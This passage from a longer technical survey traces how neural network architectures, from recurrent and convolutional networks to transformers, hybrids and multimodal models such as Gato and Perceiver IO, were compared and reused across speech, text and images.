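| Output symbols | letters or pairs of letters, space, apostrophe, blank | about 6,000 characters, including the Roman alphabet |
| Written characters per second of speech | 14.1 | 3.3 |
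| Separate language model | predicts words; trained on 250 million lines of text | predicts characters; trained on 8 billion lines |
| Candidate transcripts kept during the search | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled speech | 11,940 hours | 9,400 hours |

The network outputs pairs of letters because CTC needs at least one time step per output symbol, and English has so many letters per second that coarse time steps leave too few steps. When the convolution moved four frames at a time, the word error rate was 11.9 percent with single letters and 9.9 percent with pairs. Mandarin didn't need letter pairs. Its tones change a word's meaning, and some earlier systems had to model them explicitly, but this network learned them from data.

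Amodei and colleagues compared their speech recognition system with people paid to transcribe the same English recordings. On one set of newspaper sentences read aloud, the system got 3.6 percent of words wrong and the people got 5.0 percent wrong. But on speech recorded in real noise, the system got 21.8 percent wrong and the people 11.8 percent. On 100 short Mandarin queries, the system got 3.7 percent of characters wrong, while a group of five people working together got 4.0 percent wrong.

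Improvements to the design carried over from English to Mandarin, as they had from photographs to sound, though here the task changed within a single modality. Going from one recurrent layer to seven lowered the English word error rate from 14.4 to 9.5 percent and the Mandarin character error rate from 7.1 to 5.8. More training data also reduced errors. The same English network's error rate fell from 29.2 percent with 120 hours of speech to 13.8 with 1,200 hours and 8.5 with 12,000.

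The final English network used simple recurrent layers without gates. In networks with 38 million weights and one recurrent layer, GRUs had an error rate of 10.5 percent, compared with 14.4 percent for simple layers. At 100 million weights the error rates were nearly the same, at 7.8 percent for the GRU network and 7.7 percent for a simple network with more layers. So the gates, which had helped so much on TIMIT, no longer helped once the network was large and deep and was trained on thousands of hours of speech.

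### Translation with an encoder and a decoder

CTC works only when the output follows the order of the input and is no longer than it. Speech meets both conditions, but translation can break both, because languages order their words differently and a translation can be longer than its source. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used two LSTMs for translation instead. The encoder processes the source sentence, and the decoder starts from the encoder's last state. The decoder then gives probabilities for the first word of the translation, takes the chosen word as its next input, and continues until it produces an end marker.

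Each LSTM had four layers of 1,000 cells. Every layer passed on a cell state and a hidden state, so the decoder received the whole sentence as 8,000 numbers. The full network had 384 million weights, but only 64 million were in the recurrent layers. The rest converted words to numbers and back, for a vocabulary of 160,000 English and 80,000 French words. Training on 12 million sentence pairs took about ten days on eight graphics processors.

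A single network scored 30.6 BLEU translating English to French, below the 33.3 of a phrase-based system. Combining the predictions of five networks raised the score to 34.8. The best existing system, built with much more specialized work, scored 37.0. When Sutskever and colleagues fed in the source sentences backwards, a single network's score rose from about 26 to 30.6, probably because this put the first words of the source next to the first words of the translation.

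### Captions, parse trees and pixels

Once translation worked this way, researchers looked for other tasks they could treat as translation. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) replaced the encoder with a convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. An LSTM received the output of that network's last hidden layer once, in place of a first word, and then wrote a caption. The convolutional weights stayed fixed during training because adjusting them made the captions worse.

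On COCO, a collection of photographs with five human captions each, the system scored 27.7 BLEU, while human captions scored 21.7 when compared with the other people's captions of the same photograph. The higher score doesn't mean the system wrote better captions. On another collection, human judges rated its captions 2.4 out of 4 on average and captions by people 3.9. Its top caption was a sentence from the training data in 80 percent of cases. An improved version, described in a later paper of the same name (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016), tied for first place with a Microsoft team in the 2015 COCO contest.

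Parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, looks even less like translation, because the answer is a tree. Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues (2014), in *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, wrote each tree as a string of brackets. "Dogs bark" becomes something like (S (NP XX) (VP XX)), a sentence made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and the decoder learns to write such strings. The usual score is F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser finds. The training setup affected it strongly:

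| Network | Training sentences | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM pair | 40,000 parsed by people | below 70 |
| LSTM pair with attention | 40,000 parsed by people | 88.3 |
| LSTM pair | about 7 million, nearly all parsed by one existing parser | 90.5 |
| LSTM pair with attention | about 11 million, nearly all parsed identically by two parsers | 92.5 |

The existing parser scored 90.4 when trained on the human data. The 92.5 was a new record for a network with no built-in knowledge of grammar, and only 0.8 percent of its trees had mismatched brackets. However, the millions of extra training sentences came from parsers that experts had designed for grammar. The general design could match those parsers only with attention or with a vast amount of their output. Kitaev and Klein (2018), in *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder*, later reached 95.1 by replacing the LSTM encoder of a dedicated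 parser with attention and using pretrained word representations.

Recurrence also worked on images, although an image has no natural beginning or end. In *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016) generated pictures row by row, predicting each colour value from the pixels above and to the left. A plain LSTM would need 1,024 steps to process a 32 by 32 image. Their best version needs 63, because it shifts each row by one pixel and computes a whole diagonal at once, while still having access to everything above and to the left.

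The score is the number of bits needed to store one colour value, which is 8 without compression. On a standard set of small photographs, this PixelRNN needed 3.00 bits, compared with the earlier record of 3.47. PixelCNN, the convolutional version whose approach WaveNet's designers later adapted to sound, needed 3.14 but trained faster because it could process all positions of a training image at once. The difference between PixelRNN and PixelCNN is about 430 bits per picture, out of more than 9,000. Van den Oord and colleagues link the ranking to how much of the picture each network could take into account.

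### Trading recurrence for convolution

PixelRNN and PixelCNN raise the question of whether the choice of operation matters much. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, tested this on eleven tasks that researchers had long used to compare recurrent networks. Their convolutional network (TCN) was a plain stack of causal, dilated layers, each with a shortcut that adds its input to its output. They changed little about the TCN between tasks except its size, depth and kernel width. On most tasks, they kept the TCN and the recurrent networks at about the same size. They searched for good training settings for the recurrent networks but tuned the TCN very little. The table shows seven of the tasks, with the best published result for each at the time.

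| Task | Measure | Simple RNN | GRU | LSTM | TCN | Best specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one pixel at a time | accuracy (%) | 21.5 | 96.2 | 87.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Bach chorales | loss | 8.91 | 8.43 | 8.45 | 8.10 | 3.47 |
| Folk tunes | loss | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.29 | 3.07 | 1.32 |
| Penn Treebank (0.9 million words) | perplexity | 114.5 | 92.5 | 78.9 | 88.7 | 47.7 |
| WikiText-103 (103 million words) | perplexity | – | – | 48.4 | 45.2 | 40.4 |
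| Last words of novel passages | perplexity | 14,725 | – | 4,186 | 1,279 | 138 |
| Wikipedia, by character | bits per character | 1.69 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

The TCN beat the LSTM on ten of the eleven tasks, all except the small Penn Treebank. The most surprising result was on memory, which was supposed to be the strength of recurrent networks. One task was to repeat ten digits after a long run of zeros. The TCN did this perfectly at every length tested, while the LSTM's accuracy fell below 20 percent before the gap reached 50 steps. In theory, a recurrent network can retain information forever, but training doesn't necessarily find weights that let it.

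On music and text, switching between the two generic networks usually changed the score much less than moving to the best specialized model. On the Penn Treebank, the LSTM and the TCN are about 10 points apart, and the specialized model, an elaborate LSTM, is 31 points ahead of the better of the two. Convolution and recurrence are therefore roughly interchangeable as starting points, which supports the idea of one flexible family of networks. But most of the remaining progress on these tasks came from work on details, and some of those details don't transfer between tasks. A kernel width of 3 was best for predicting words, but widths of 3 or less did no better than guessing in the digit-copying task.

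### The fixed summary and the wait for the previous step

Recurrent networks had two limits that better gates couldn't remove. The first was the fixed size of the summary. Sutskever's encoder turns a sentence into 8,000 numbers whether it has five words or fifty. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014) found that translations by smaller networks of this kind got much worse as sentences grew longer, and suggests that the summary was too small to hold long sentences. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) reports that quality starts to fall at around 20 words and proposes splitting long sentences.

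The evidence is mixed, since Sutskever and colleagues had no such trouble with long sentences after they reversed the input. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio presented a more lasting solution in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Their encoder keeps one state for every source word, and the decoder uses attention to draw on the states relevant to the next word. Translations improved at all lengths, most clearly for long sentences. Adding attention also raised the parser's score from below 70 to 88.3.

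The second limit is speed. Each hidden state depends on the one before it, so a sequence of 1,000 steps requires 1,000 rounds of calculation in a row. Graphics processors are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, and a recurrent layer may leave much of that capacity idle. Convolution and attention can process all positions of a training sequence together, though all three methods must still write new text sequentially, because each word depends on the previous one. The transformer kept attention and dropped recurrence, which made much larger training runs practical. After 2017 it replaced the LSTM in most language tasks.

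### Recurrence returns in hybrid models

With attention, a model has to compare each new token (a word or a fragment of one) with all earlier tokens and store data about every one of them. A text of 1,000 tokens involves about half a million comparisons per attention layer, and a text of a million tokens involves 500 billion. A recurrent layer does the same amount of work at every step and needs no more storage for a long text than for a short one. Researchers wanted a recurrent layer that could also train in parallel.

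The solution was to remove the tanh between steps, which makes the update linear. Kimi Linear, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, uses a layer called Kimi Delta Attention. Despite the name, this is a recurrent layer. Its state is a matrix *M* that works as a lookup table. For each token, the layer computes a key *k*, which acts as an address, and a value *v* to store there. In the form given by *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), with the symbols changed slightly, the update is

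$$M_t = M_{t-1}D_t + \beta_t\,\big(v_t - M_{t-1}D_t k_t\big)\,k_t^{\top}$$

First, *D* shrinks the old contents, much like the LSTM's forget gate. The layer then looks up what the table currently returns for the new key, compares this with the new value, and corrects a fraction β of the difference. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, the table then returns exactly *v* for that key. In Gated DeltaNet, a slightly older layer, *D* is a single number for the whole table. Kimi's version has a separate factor for each dimension of the key, so it can keep some contents and discard others.

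In this update the old table is only multiplied and added to, and the other quantities don't depend on it. For a table with a single entry, the update has the form *m*ₜ = *a*ₜ*m*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ, and two steps in a row give

$$m_2 = a_2a_1\,m_0 + (a_2b_1 + b_2)$$

which has the same form as one step. A computer can therefore merge steps 1 and 2 while it merges steps 3 and 4, then merge the results, and so cover 1,024 steps in ten rounds. A tanh between the steps would make this impossible.

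The table still has a fixed size, so its summary is again limited, and linear layers alone tend to be poor at retrieving exact details from a long text. Developers therefore keep some attention layers. Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, also from 2025, both use three linear recurrent layers for every attention layer, so only a quarter of the layers need storage that grows with the text.

It is less clear whether hybrids are better or just more efficient. Lynskey, in *Beyond Standard LLMs*, a set of notes on an essay by Sebastian Raschka, describes them as slightly less accurate but much more efficient on long texts. The American institute Ai2 got a more favourable result when it trained hybrids and transformers for comparison. Its Olmo Hybrid, which has three Gated DeltaNet layers per attention layer, matched the transformers at 7 billion weights after training on substantially fewer tokens.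 The accompanying paper, *Olmo Hybrid*, also argues on theoretical grounds that the combination can express more than either kind of layer alone. But 7 billion weights is small by current standards, and the Chinese company MiniMax returned to full attention in its M2 model after using linear attention in most layers of its predecessor, M1.

Hybrids were nevertheless common among models with public weights by early 2026. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists Qwen 3.5, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, IBM's Granite 4 and Kimi Linear, and notes that Kimi Linear was a smaller release than Moonshot's flagship K2 models. The role of recurrence is harder to establish for the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. Moonshot's launch statement for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reproduces in part, gives a size of 3 trillion weights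 and a context of a million tokens, a length at which linear layers would save a great deal of computation. The statement doesn't specify the mix of layers, and it describes the model as an upgrade of Kimi K3 that used far more compute in the later stages of training.

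## Attention, and single networks trained on images, speech and text

In June 2017, a group at Google published the transformer, which used attention as its main operation rather than as an addition to a recurrent or convolutional network. That month, nearly the same group published MultiModel, a network with a single set of weights for images, speech and text. MultiModel came closer to a single general network, but the transformer had far more influence. Within about five years, researchers had applied the transformer to most kinds of data with few changes, and most later attempts at a single general network built on it.

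### Attention, step by step

An attention layer receives one vector per token. Three trained matrices turn each vector into three new ones, a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of all tokens to decide how relevant each one is, and then averages the values accordingly. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write this as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big)V$$

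where the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, and *d*ₖ is the length of a key. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, so the scores become positive shares that sum to 1.

Take the three tokens "Mary hurt herself", with keys of four numbers and values of two. Suppose the query for "herself" is (2, 0, 1, 0). The calculation for that token is then:

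| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| hurt | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 1) |
| herself | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The output is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1) = (0.91, 0.33), so the new vector for "herself" draws mostly on "Mary". These numbers are invented, but in a real network, training finds matrices that produce useful numbers. The calculation doesn't use the distance between the two words, so the same matrices could also link them in "Mary, who was late again, hurt herself".

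The scores are divided by √*d*ₖ because they tend to grow with the length of the keys. Without the division, the share of "Mary" in the example would be 0.87, and with keys of 64 numbers a single token would often get a share close to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspect that the gradient of the softmax then becomes so small that gradient descent can hardly adjust the network.

Each layer of their transformer runs eight such calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, so one can link pronouns to names while another links verbs to objects. A small fully connected network then processes each position separately, widening its vector from 512 numbers to 2,048 and narrowing it again. The encoder and decoder each have six of these layers. The decoder sets the scores of later words to minus infinity, which makes their share zero. It also has additional attention steps that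 use the encoder's output.

Attention by itself ignores order. If "Mary" and "hurt" swapped places in the example, the output for "herself" would be the same. The transformer therefore adds a position vector to every token. Vaswani and colleagues computed these vectors from sine and cosine waves, and found that learning them during training instead gave nearly identical results.

### What attention costs and what it assumes

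An attention layer connects any two tokens in one step, but the number of operations it needs grows with the square of the sequence length. For *n* tokens with vectors of length *d*, attention needs on the order of *n*²*d* operations, a recurrent layer needs *nd*², and a convolutional layer with kernels of width *k* needs *knd*². For a 50-token sentence with vectors of length 512, that is about 1.3 million operations for attention, 13 million for recurrence and 39 million for convolution of width 3. Attention and recurrence need the same number at 512 tokens, and at 10,000 tokens attention needs about 20 times as many, which is why some developers now use hybrid models.

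The larger transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, two points more than the best earlier result, which had combined several networks. A smaller version scored 27.3 with about a third of the training compute of Gehring's convolutional system, which had scored 25.16 a month earlier.

Attention also builds in fewer assumptions about the data than convolution does, because it fixes neither which inputs can interact nor a weight for each offset. It builds in more than a fully connected layer, because it applies the same matrices at every position, but the network still has to learn from the data which positions belong together. A designer who moves it to a new modality therefore has fewer assumptions to remove. However, the network needs more examples, because it has to learn things that are built into a convolutional network, such as that neighbouring pixels are related.

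### Eight tasks in one network

MultiModel differs in design from the transformer but uses a similar form of attention, and all seven people who built it also worked on the transformer. Kaiser and colleagues trained it on a collection of recorded speech, ImageNet, image captioning, parsing, and translation in four directions.

Each kind of data enters through its own small network. The text network splits text into fragments from a vocabulary of 8,000 and looks up a vector for each. The image network shrinks the picture through a stack of convolution and pooling steps that ends with 1,024 channels, and the sound network is a similar but deeper stack. A fourth network turns the output into scores for categories. Tasks that use the same kind of data share these networks, so all four translation directions use the same text network.

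The shared body receives a variable-length sequence of vectors. An encoder of six convolutional blocks, with kernels of width 3 and 15, processes the sequence. A decoder that uses convolution and attention then produces the output one token at a time. The encoder and decoder each contain a mixture-of-experts layer, made up of 240 small fully connected networks (the experts) and a trained gate that selects four of them for each input. This lets the layer have a great many weights while using only a few at a time.

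Several of the tasks turn text into text, so the network needs a signal for which one to perform. Kaiser and colleagues start every output with a command token, such as one that means "translate into English" or "write a parse tree". Each command has its own vector, which is learned during training along with the network's other weights.

The joint network reached 86 percent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, where the best system reached 95 percent. In translation, it scored 21.2 BLEU from English to German and 30.5 from English to French, compared with 26.0 and 40.5 for the best systems. The transformer, from almost the same people in the same month, scored 28.4 and 41.8, so the more general network performed much worse here. Kaiser and colleagues had not yet spent much time tuning it and expected the gap to shrink.

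They also trained the same kind of network on single tasks, to see whether the tasks helped one another:

| Task | Measure | Trained alone | Trained on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | accuracy | 67% | 66% |
| English to German | accuracy per token | 71% | 72% |
| Speech | accuracy per token | 23% | 41% |
| Parsing | accuracy per token | 97% | 98% |
| Parsing | fully correct trees | 11.7% | 14.5% |

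Performance improved on tasks with little data and hardly changed on tasks with a lot. Some of the improvement is easy to explain, since speech transcripts and parse trees both involve English text, which is plentiful in the translation data. More surprisingly, training on parsing and ImageNet together raised the share of correct trees from 11.7 to 12.7 percent, although photographs contain no grammar. Kaiser and colleagues conjecture that the two tasks share some basic computations. They may, but the difference is one percentage point, and the paper gives no margin of error.

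The comparison also favours the joint network in two ways. It had 240 experts in each mixture layer, while the single-task networks had 60. Each task also had its own machine updating the shared weights, so those weights received more training in total. Either difference could explain part of the gain in speech. The paper measures accuracy per token on development data and gives no word error rate for MultiModel, so its 41 percent accuracy can't be compared with the word error rates of Baidu's system.

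The ablations are more convincing. Removing attention lowered accuracy on English to French translation from 76 to 72 percent, and removing the experts lowered it to 74. On ImageNet, accuracy stayed at 67 percent without attention and fell to 66 without the experts. Both components came from work on language, and including them did not lower accuracy on images. MultiModel therefore supports the claim of "the same architecture" in its strongest sense, shared weights, but it combined parts from different fields, and each part helped mainly in the field it came from.

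### Images as sequences of patches

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer to photographs with as few changes as they could. Attention compares every input with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of inputs. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, which would take 2.5 billion comparisons per attention calculation. They instead cut the picture into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, called patches, which take only about 38,000. Each patch is a list of 768 colour values, and one trained matrix turns this list into a vector. After that, the network treats patches as it would treat words. The two smaller versions, with 12 and 24 layers, took their sizes from BERT, a transformer that Google had built for language in 2018.

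Almost nothing in the design of this vision transformer (ViT) reflects that images have two dimensions. The position vectors start out random, so if someone rearranged the patches of every picture in the same way, the network would learn just as well. It learned the layout of a picture from examples. After training, neighbouring patches had similar position vectors, and rows and columns were visible in the pattern of similarities.

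The vision transformer needed a lot of training pictures to outperform convolutional networks. Trained on the 1.3 million pictures of ImageNet, it was a few percentage points worse than convolutional ResNets of similar size, and larger versions did worse than smaller ones. Larger versions no longer did worse when trained on ImageNet's full collection of 14 million pictures. With 303 million pictures from JFT, a private Google collection, the largest version was right on its first guess for 88.55 percent of ImageNet test pictures. A large ResNet trained on the same collection reached 87.54 percent and took four times as much processor time. In a more controlled comparison, vision transformers needed a half to a quarter of the compute that ResNets did for the same performance. Networks that put a ResNet in front of the transformer did slightly better when compute was limited, but the difference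 disappeared in larger models. Dosovitskiy and colleagues conclude that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", meaning the assumptions about images built into a network's design.

This is a shared design in the sense defined earlier. It is also stronger evidence than the image networks that Hershey's group applied to sound, because the move from sentences to photographs was a bigger change of modality and needed less redesign.

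Speech researchers adopted attention in the same way. *Transformer with Bidirectional Decoder for Speech Recognition* (2020) uses Vaswani's formula unchanged, including the division by √*d*ₖ. Recordings make long sequences, so speech transformers usually shorten them first, often with a few convolutional layers.

### Convolution with the same budget

The ResNets in these comparisons were an older design, so the results don't establish that attention is better than convolution, or that this one idea improved several fields at once. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) points out that vision transformers and convolutional networks also differed in their training procedure and in many smaller design choices, so comparing whole systems doesn't isolate the effect of attention. To find out which differences mattered, the paper updated a convolutional network step by step with choices borrowed from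 transformers, but left out attention.

In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained a purely convolutional network with a comparable amount of computing. They used NFNet, a design from about the time of the first vision transformers, and changed only its size and simple settings such as the learning rate. They trained it on about four billion labelled pictures, then trained it further on ImageNet. Computing is measured below in thousands of core-hours on the same type of Google chip.

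| Network | Main operation | Core-hours (thousands) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolution | 110 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | attention | about 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | attention | about 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | attention | about 280 | 90.45% |

The NFNet reached 90.4 percent after one further change to the last stage of training. The best NFNet trained without extra images had reached 86.8 percent, so data and compute made far more difference than the choice between convolution and attention. Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed network.

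The comparison is imperfect because the vision transformers' scores come from earlier papers, which used a slightly smaller version of the image collection, and Smith and colleagues estimated the training times themselves. Their NFNets were also optimized for this particular chip and do less well on others. Still, modern convolutional networks apparently closed a two- to fourfold gap in compute. Smith and colleagues accept that transformers may have a practical advantage because the same components can serve several modalities. If they are right, transformers spread through vision more because attention works tolerably well on nearly everything than because it suits images, and one improvement can then benefit many fields.

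### One design for any input

Cutting a picture into patches is still a design choice specific to pictures. Jaegle, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Perceiver IO*, tried to remove such choices by reducing the computation attention needs enough to use it on raw data. Their network has a fixed number of internal vectors. One attention step transfers information from the input to these vectors, a deep stack of attention layers processes only the internal vectors, and a last attention step produces the outputs. For a text of 2,048 bytes and 256 internal vectors, the first step takes about 524,000 comparisons, an eighth of the number in each layer of ordinary attention. Each layer in the deep stack takes only 65,536. The computation grows in proportion to the length of the input instead of its square.

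On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, Perceiver IO scored 81.0 from raw bytes. BERT scored 81.1 using a vocabulary of word fragments, but a version of BERT that processed bytes with similar compute scored only 71.5. Perceiver IO also estimated optical flow, which is how far each pixel moves between two frames of a video. Researchers had built some of the most elaborate architectures in vision for this problem. On one standard test, Perceiver IO's average error was 2.42 pixels, against 2.57 for RAFT, a specialized network. On another, RAFT had the lower error, 4.23 against 4.98. After training on JFT, Perceiver IO reached 84.5 percent on ImageNet without two-dimensional convolutions.

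Nearly all of this is evidence for a shared design, because the network had different weights for each problem. People still chose by hand what to put into the query that the last attention step needs for each output: a position for text, the pixel's own features for optical flow, and a separate trained vector for each task. The optical flow training also altered the training pictures using settings that others had tuned for RAFT.

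In two cases, Jaegle and colleagues trained one set of weights on several tasks. Training on eight GLUE tasks together raised the average score from 81.0 to 81.8. In the other case, one network had to compress and reconstruct video, sound and a category label together. All three had to fit into a limited number of internal vectors, so improving one could make another worse. When training emphasized video and sound, the network identified the right category for about 10 percent of clips. More emphasis on the label raised this to 45 percent but made the reconstructed video worse.

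### Gato's 604 tasks

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) took weight sharing much further in *A Generalist Agent*. Their network, Gato, is a transformer that uses the same 1.2 billion weights to play Atari games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. They stress that this goes beyond sharing an architecture, which was already common in game-playing AI.

Gato turns all its data into a single sequence of tokens. Text becomes numbers from 0 to 31,999, one for each word fragment in the vocabulary. A button press is already a whole number. Joint angles and motor forces are continuous, so Gato squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1, sorts it into one of 1,024 bins, and numbers the bins from 32,000 to 33,023. Pictures enter as patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and each patch passes through a small convolutional block. The network learns to predict the next token wherever that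 token is text or an action, and an example of the task at the start of the sequence indicates what to do. It plays a game by predicting which button a good player would press next.

Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of the 604 control tasks. The experts were mostly specialized networks, and Gato learned the tasks by imitating recordings of their play. Its conversation was often superficial or wrong. Text and pictures made up about 15 percent of its training.

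Whether training on some of Gato's tasks helped with others depended on how similar the tasks were. Reed and colleagues tested this by training a smaller version of Gato on different parts of the data, then adapting it to four tasks it had not seen. Training on all the data worked best for balancing a pole. Training on only text and pictures did not help with the pole, made performance worse on a simulated assembly task, and improved it in a three-dimensional maze-like world whose scenes look fairly natural. On the Atari game Boxing, a network that started from random weights did better than all the pretrained ones, perhaps because the game looks like nothing else in the data.

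In a second experiment, a network with the same architecture and size as Gato, trained only on 51 Atari games, beat the average human on 44 of them. Gato did so on 23. The difference comes either from sharing the weights with hundreds of other tasks or from spending less of the training on Atari. Reed and colleagues think a larger Gato might do as well, but they had kept it small enough to control a robot in real time.

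### A language model reused for pictures

Gato learned its tasks together, whereas Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, tested whether a network trained only on text could work on other data without retraining its main layers. They took GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019, and froze its attention and fully connected layers. They trained only the input and output layers, the position vectors and some scaling factors, which together made up less than 0.1 percent of the 124 million weights in the standard version.

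The frozen network seemed to do about as well as transformers trained in full. It recalled and compared strings of bits perfectly. It classified 98.0 percent of handwritten digits correctly, against 99.1 percent for the fully trained transformers, and assigned 12.7 percent of proteins to the correct one of 1,195 classes, against 9 percent. If this had held up, it would have been strong evidence for generality, because the network would have learned most of what it needed for vision and biology from text alone.

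Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tasks and found that the result depended on a single setting. Lu and colleagues had used the same learning rate, 0.001, for almost everything. The frozen network tolerated it, but for the fully trained networks it lay just below the point where performance collapses. Rothermel's group tried a wide range of learning rates for every version and got these accuracies, in percent:

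| Network | Nested arithmetic | Digits | Small photographs | Photographs, pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, weights from text | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Fully trained from random weights | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Fully trained, starting from text | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Full training performed best on every task, usually by a wide margin. The researchers also found that the original code had cut off the longer arithmetic problems and left out the closing brackets, which made many of the problems impossible to solve.

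Part of the original claim still holds, since training on text does help with pictures, though much less than Lu and colleagues had thought. Among the frozen networks, weights from text always beat random ones. When all the weights could change, starting from text improved accuracy on the pixel-by-pixel photographs by almost six points and made little difference elsewhere. The results are also a reason for caution about comparisons between architectures in general, because the choice of learning rate can change the ranking. On the arithmetic task, each learning rate that Rothermel and colleagues tried between 0.00001 and 0.001 produced a different ranking of the four versions.

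### How current models turn images and sound into tokens

As of 2026, the leading commercial models accept text and pictures, and many also accept sound and video. Their developers publish little about how the models handle these inputs, but open research describes two main approaches, which *More Than Seeing* (2026) calls modular and native.

A modular system starts from a finished language model. According to *Generalist Multimodal AI* (Munikoti, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a separate network for each modality, usually pretrained and often frozen, first turns a picture or a recording into vectors. A smaller trained component, the projection, then converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. Systems usually merge a video's pictures and sound by alternating between picture tokens and sound tokens from successive windows of time, according to *OmniScope* (2026).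 The modalities share the large language model but have separate encoders, which are much like MultiModel's modality networks.

A native system trains one network on all modalities from the start. Many of these systems convert everything into discrete tokens. For pictures and sound, an encoder turns each small piece into a vector, finds the most similar vector in a fixed table, and outputs that entry's number. The network can then predict the next piece of a picture in the same way as the next word, and a decoder turns the predicted numbers back into pixels or sound. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, use tables of about 131,000 entries each for text and pictures and 4,000 for sound, which they encode at 40 tokens per second. Ten seconds of sound therefore take 400 tokens, compared with 1,000 frames in a typical spectrogram. *Dynin-Omni*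 (2026) describes a model that puts text, picture and speech tokens into a single vocabulary, so its transformer has no separate input pathway for each modality. The encoders that produce the tokens are still specialized networks that had to be trained beforehand.

Other models have no separate image encoder. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models to compare designs. Their simplest design splits each picture into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and one trained matrix converts each patch's raw pixels into a vector, as in the vision transformer. This design did as well as one with a separate image encoder when both were trained from scratch with the same compute, and slightly better at small sizes. The models produced only text, so the result doesn't cover generating pictures, but a general network needed almost no vision-specific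 parts to understand them.

Shukor's group also tried mixture-of-experts layers and got much better results. Without being assigned a modality, many of the experts specialized in either text or pictures, especially in the first and last layers. Letting the gate choose experts worked better than assigning them to each modality by rule. Tong, Fan and colleagues at Meta and New York University similarly found in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) that giving text and pictures separate fully connected layers, while still sharing attention, improved text prediction, image generation and answers to questions about pictures. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) also recommends sharing attention and separating the fully connected layers. One set of weights can therefore contain partly separate networks for different modalities, so the sharing of weights is a matter of degree. By contrast,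 *Omni-C* (2026) uses a single transformer encoder, without experts, for images, sound and text, and reports results competitive with those of separate encoders, with almost a third of the weights.

### Whether modalities help each other

Joint training improved MultiModel's results on tasks with little data, but Gato's results were mixed. Later studies tried to measure the effect of joint training systematically. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023) found that pairs of modalities compete in small models and can help each other in large ones. It used a series of smaller runs to predict the model size and amount of data at which the benefit would start to outweigh the harm, a threshold it calls the competition barrier. A larger model trained on speech and text then crossed the barrier as predicted.

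Khandelwal and colleagues extended this to three modalities, with 268 training runs and models of up to 8.3 billion weights. They describe the effect of one modality on another as a change in the useful amount of data:

$$D_m^{\text{eff}} = D_m \exp\Big(\sum_{k\neq m} v_{k\to m}\,h_k\Big)$$

Here *D*ₘ is the number of training tokens from modality *m*, *h*ₖ is the share of modality *k* in the whole mixture, and *v* measures how much *k* helps or hurts *m*. If pictures made up 30 percent of the mixture and their *v* for sound were −1, the sound data would be worth only 74 percent of their actual amount. (The full formula also corrects for repeated data and for modalities competing for the network's capacity.)

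In these measurements, text and pictures interfered with each other, and pictures interfered strongly with sound, but sound had almost no effect on either. The best use of extra compute for text and pictures was to increase data and weights about equally, while sound gained more from extra weights.

Tong and colleagues got a more favorable result for text. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same amount of text plus an equal number of tokens of other data. Adding uncaptioned video let a model predict ordinary web text as well as the text-only model did, or slightly better. Adding captioned pictures made prediction slightly worse, which they attribute to the difference in language between captions and normal text. On a second, less typical collection of text, all the mixtures did somewhat worse than text alone.

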